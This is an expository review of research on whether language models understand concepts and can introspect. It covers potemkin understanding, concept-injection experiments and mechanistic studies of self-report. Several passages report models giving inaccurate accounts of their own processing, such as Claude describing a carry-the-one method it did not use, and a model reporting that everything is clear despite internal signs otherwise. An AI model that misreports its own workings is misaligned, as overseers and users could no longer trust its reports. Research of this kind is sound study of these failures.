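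### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually conclude that the pupil understands what a haiku is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this conclusion is safe for language models. They treated a correct definition as an implicit claim to understand, rather than asking the models whether they understood, and checked whether the models could use the concept.

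Mancoridis and colleagues start from how people misunderstand concepts. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus, all with the same mistake, so one good question is enough to expose the error. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, which assigns 1 to every text that the person thinks fits the concept and 0 to every other text. Let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people answer correctly only if f = f*. Such a set can test people's understanding because they misunderstand concepts in relatively few ways. If language models can misunderstand concepts in other ways, they may answer the keystone questions correctly even though f differs from f*. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the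 Great.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to sort examples from non-examples, produce their own examples, and edit texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, the model correctly said no.

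The researchers also measured how consistent each model was with itself. In one test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later classified it as one or the other. In another, it wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded answers that it had made slightly wrong on purpose, so that a model that marked every answer correct would not pass. On tasks where guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, the researchers doubled the error rates, so that 1 means no better than chance.

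| Task | Published score | Range across models | Actual share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting examples | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | about 27% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Editing texts | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |
| Recognising its own examples | 0.22 | 0.03–0.64 | about 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 0.36–0.86 | about 31% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling seems to inflate the numbers and makes the tables confusing. There is good reason to show how close the models came to guessing, but the objection is fair. The published scores make sorting look harder for the models than producing or editing examples, although the models made fewer errors when sorting.

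A more serious problem is the claim that no human would define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Pupils memorise definitions they can't use, which is why teachers also ask for examples. Mancoridis and colleagues replied by requiring the models to sort some examples correctly as well, and found that this made them only slightly more likely to pass further questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone with a 95 per cent chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. They also defended the difficulty of the tasks by showing mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but giving people the same tasks would have been more convincing.

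Their definition also makes understanding all or nothing, because a single mistake means that f differs from f*. If understanding comes in degrees, a model that defines slant rhyme and recognises three-quarters of the examples partly understands it. Still, the results are good evidence that these models were worse at using concepts than their correct definitions would lead people to expect.

It is less clear whether the models' concepts were incoherent, as the researchers concluded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 disagreed with their own examples far more often than the other models, yet they were among the three best at grading their own answers, so the two tests don't seem to measure the same weakness. The LessWrong author thought recognising one's own examples was a useful test, and wanted to know whether models do better at it when they reason step by step before answering. There is a hint of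 this in the published figures. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, scored 0.04, better than the 0.13 scored by DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. But R1 did worse than V3 at editing texts and at grading its own answers.

More recent models can also fail to notice when a definition is wrong. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes giving models definitions of technical terms, some with an essential part missing or changed. In 78 cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both accepted a false definition while reasoning step by step, although at least one model that didn't reason first rejected it.

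One false definition described redundant parts that stay inactive "until a failure occurs", without specifying what has to fail. GPT-5.2 accepted it, but in its reasoning it restated the definition as if it mentioned the failure of the main part. Opus 4.6 supplied the missing part of another definition in its own words, then called the incomplete version correct. Both models evidently knew what the terms meant but mistakenly read that knowledge into the text, as careful human readers also do. Models that knew less, or took the wording more literally, noticed the gap. So these errors are better evidence that the models failed to compare the text with what they knew than that they didn't understand the concepts. This failure would matter a great deal to a student who asked a model to check a definition.

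### Describing how it did a sum

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It seemed to run two processes in parallel, one that estimated the total and another that determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

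The model's training text contains many of people's explanations of how they add, but no descriptions of what happens inside the model when it adds. Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, the model gave a standard explanation that would have been plausible whether or not it had observed its own processing.

The model's explanation correctly describes how to add, but not how the model got its answer. It is still some evidence that the model understands addition, because it states a method that works for any two numbers. One would also have to check that the model can follow the method with longer numbers and understands why the method involves carrying the 1. Tracing a model's calculations is only approximate, and a false report about one sum doesn't show that all such reports are false.

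Models can learn to report accurately on some of their own choices. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices for imaginary people and then asked how much weight they had given to each consideration. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau extended the experiment and examined what changed inside the models. For example, a character named Gregor Samsa might choose a washing machine using randomly assigned weights for noise, price and three other attributes. The model learnt from his choices without seeing the weights, then had to state them as numbers in a separate conversation.

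Without any training on the characters, most of the models gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. The researchers think that common sense guided both the reports and the choices. Training the models on random weights makes the test fair, because nobody could guess those weights from common sense.

The researchers compared two stages in the training of one large model, Qwen3-32B.

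| Correlation | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Between the weights behind the model's choices and the intended weights | .82 | .92 |
| Between the weights behind its choices and the weights it reported | .25 | .83 |

At the earlier stage, the model chose well but could barely describe the basis for its choices. At the later stage, its reports were quite accurate, although nobody had trained it to give them. Smaller models learnt to choose equally well, but their reports did not become as accurate, and two of them ended up with reports that tended to contradict their choices.

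A language model processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues removed, from one layer after another, what the model had learnt there. They found that at the later stage, the model stored the characters' preferences about five or six layers earlier than before. They suspect that the parts of the model that put information into words can use the preferences only if the preferences reach them early enough. To test this, they took a smaller model that normally couldn't report its preferences and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate.

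They also compared which parts of a model mattered for choosing with which mattered for reporting. Across 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was .34 for models that gave accurate reports and .08 for models that didn't. So in this narrow setting, researchers could get some idea of whether to trust a report without reading it. The similarity is evidence that the choice and the report had a common cause, but not that the model observed itself choosing. The reports may reflect knowledge of its preferences that the model stored during training, as a person might know that they care about price without noticing themselves weigh it. The results also don't show whether the model understands anything about washing machines.

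### Do models know themselves better than others do?

An accurate report is better evidence of privileged access if another model with the same public evidence can't match it. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models to predict their own behaviour in imaginary situations. For example, a model might predict a property of the answer it would give to a question, without giving the answer. They trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better, so it apparently used information that wasn't in the examples. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complicated ones.

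One possible explanation is that the model silently works out what it would answer and then reports on the result. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would count as privileged access but deny that it would show self-monitoring. A person does something similar when they silently try to explain the tides, and the attempt gives them some evidence of whether they understand the subject. But the models in this experiment predicted features of their answers, and a model could predict its answer perfectly without knowing whether the answer was right.

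Models have shown no such advantage in judging grammar. In 2025 Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 openly available models which of two sentences was more acceptable. They also measured how probable each model found the sentences, which directly indicates what it has learnt about grammar. If a model uses this knowledge when it answers, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model. The answers did not do so, even though the models did well by both measures.

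These models could tell good sentences from bad ones, which is part of understanding a language, but showed no sign of special access to what they knew. Human speakers also make such judgments without being able to inspect the rules behind them. The results may not apply to the largest models, which the researchers didn't test.

### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey put concepts into models' internal activity and asked whether the models detected them. As a model works, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when a model received the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for similar requests about other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a different question, in text that didn't mention bread.

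He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and would do so on some trials. Then he asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before it mentioned the concept, named the concept correctly and answered coherently. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when he injected the concept at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect an injected thought.

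Because there were so few false alarms, a "yes" was strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence against one. If half the trials contain an injection and the model misses 80 per cent of those injections, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to about 44 per cent. Some denials were odd. After Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, the model said that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. When an injection was too strong, the model tended to talk about the concept without reporting anything unusual.

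The injections might simply have made the model more inclined to say yes. To check this, Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining that researchers might inject thoughts, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Models that hadn't gone through the final stage of training did no better than chance, so success seems to depend partly on how developers train models to answer questions.

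Another of his experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a model's answer as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as its own. This suggests that its answer depended on some record of its earlier state and not only on the text. But by altering that record, he could also get the model to claim a word it hadn't written, much as the conjurer deceived people about which face they had chosen.

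Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and may have invented many details of their reports, such as that a thought felt intrusive. The experiments show at most that a model can sometimes detect and name something in its own activity, and they don't show whether it understands bread or oceans.

### What did the models notice?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (March 2026), challenged even the claim about naming. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The layer strongly affected how often the models detected an injection and named the concept.

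| Model | Said it detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Three out of four of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong answers were mostly common, concrete, pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concepts. If the models had partly identified the concept, we would expect at least some near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models noticed that something was wrong without noticing what. On this view, they sometimes named the right concept because injecting "ocean" makes any model more likely to talk about oceans.

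Other experiments support this conclusion. When the researchers put the injected word in the conversation beforehand, the models became much better at naming it but only slightly better at detecting the injection. When the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, it named the right concept far less often. Correct names also tended to come later in an answer than wrong ones, perhaps because the injection took time to influence the words.

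Even Qwen's bare reports of an injection should be partly discounted. At many layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. In one setting, it claimed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers the researchers relied on, it still reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these false claims. So Qwen apparently did detect some injections, but it also tended to agree with strange suggestions.

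In May 2026 Singh and colleagues asked whether models that detect injections are responding to their internal states or to anything out of the ordinary. They added trials in which they left the model's activations untouched but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected a fair number of injections and raised few false alarms on normal trials, much as Claude had in the original test. But they also tended to call the manipulated prompts injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama still mostly chose "injection" and did little better than chance, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

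A model that can't tell where a disturbance came from may still have noticed it. Someone who feels dizzy has learnt something about their own state, even if they can't tell whether wine or an ear infection caused it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't claim that the models lack introspection. They argue that the reports don't specifically track interference with the models' activations, and that even a model that passed their test might not be monitoring itself. An alarm that displayed "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold could be very accurate without representing anything about itself. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey studied, which might have done better.

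Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the model's representations of the words before its first layer had processed them. The classifier did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues chose labels that no longer correlated with the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have been if the model had always given the more common label.

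They got a similar result with a task about conflicting beliefs. A model read a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict how strongly its activations would favour one city over the other. A classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome", or "Paris" and "Rome", matched or beat the model. The classifier is a very simple observer, and as with the job applicant's intelligence, a tie between the observer and the model doesn't prove that the model lacked access.

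### Looking for the mechanism

Researchers can measure and change everything in an open model, so they can try to find out what produces its reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) describes altering a model's activations at different places in a text without changing the text. The model had to report whether an alteration had occurred and where. Interfering with parts of the model showed that some affect whether it reports an alteration and some affect which place it names. These results identify internal causes of the reports, which experiments on the model's answers alone could not do.

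Models also seem to detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald found that in the middle layers, an injection often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no", even on trials where the model finally answered "no". This effect shrank in the last layers. A general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain it, because injections had the opposite effect in the middle layers when they asked ordinary questions whose answer was no.

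A persistent worry about all these experiments is that their results may not apply to normal use, where nobody injects concepts into a model. In October 2026, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* reported that parts of a model that detect anomalies also help it report signals that arise in its own processing. If this holds up, the experiments with injected concepts may have revealed part of a more general mechanism. But the model's reports depended on special training, and the results don't show whether models have privileged access without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that models can pass standard tests of putting internal activity into words without any access to that activity.

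*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that injected a pattern called a "pain state" into a language model, though they don't show that the model felt anything. The pattern changed the model's behaviour. Yet when researchers asked the model about its state, even while the pattern was present, it hardly ever reported pain more often than in matched trials, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. The researchers could still detect the pattern in the activations that produced these answers. After training, the same model could name the state without error.

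The model therefore didn't report the state because it had not learnt to connect it with those words, not because the state was absent or the information was inaccessible. Similarly, a model might have some internal sign that its explanation of the far-side bulge is incoherent and still report to a student that everything is clear.
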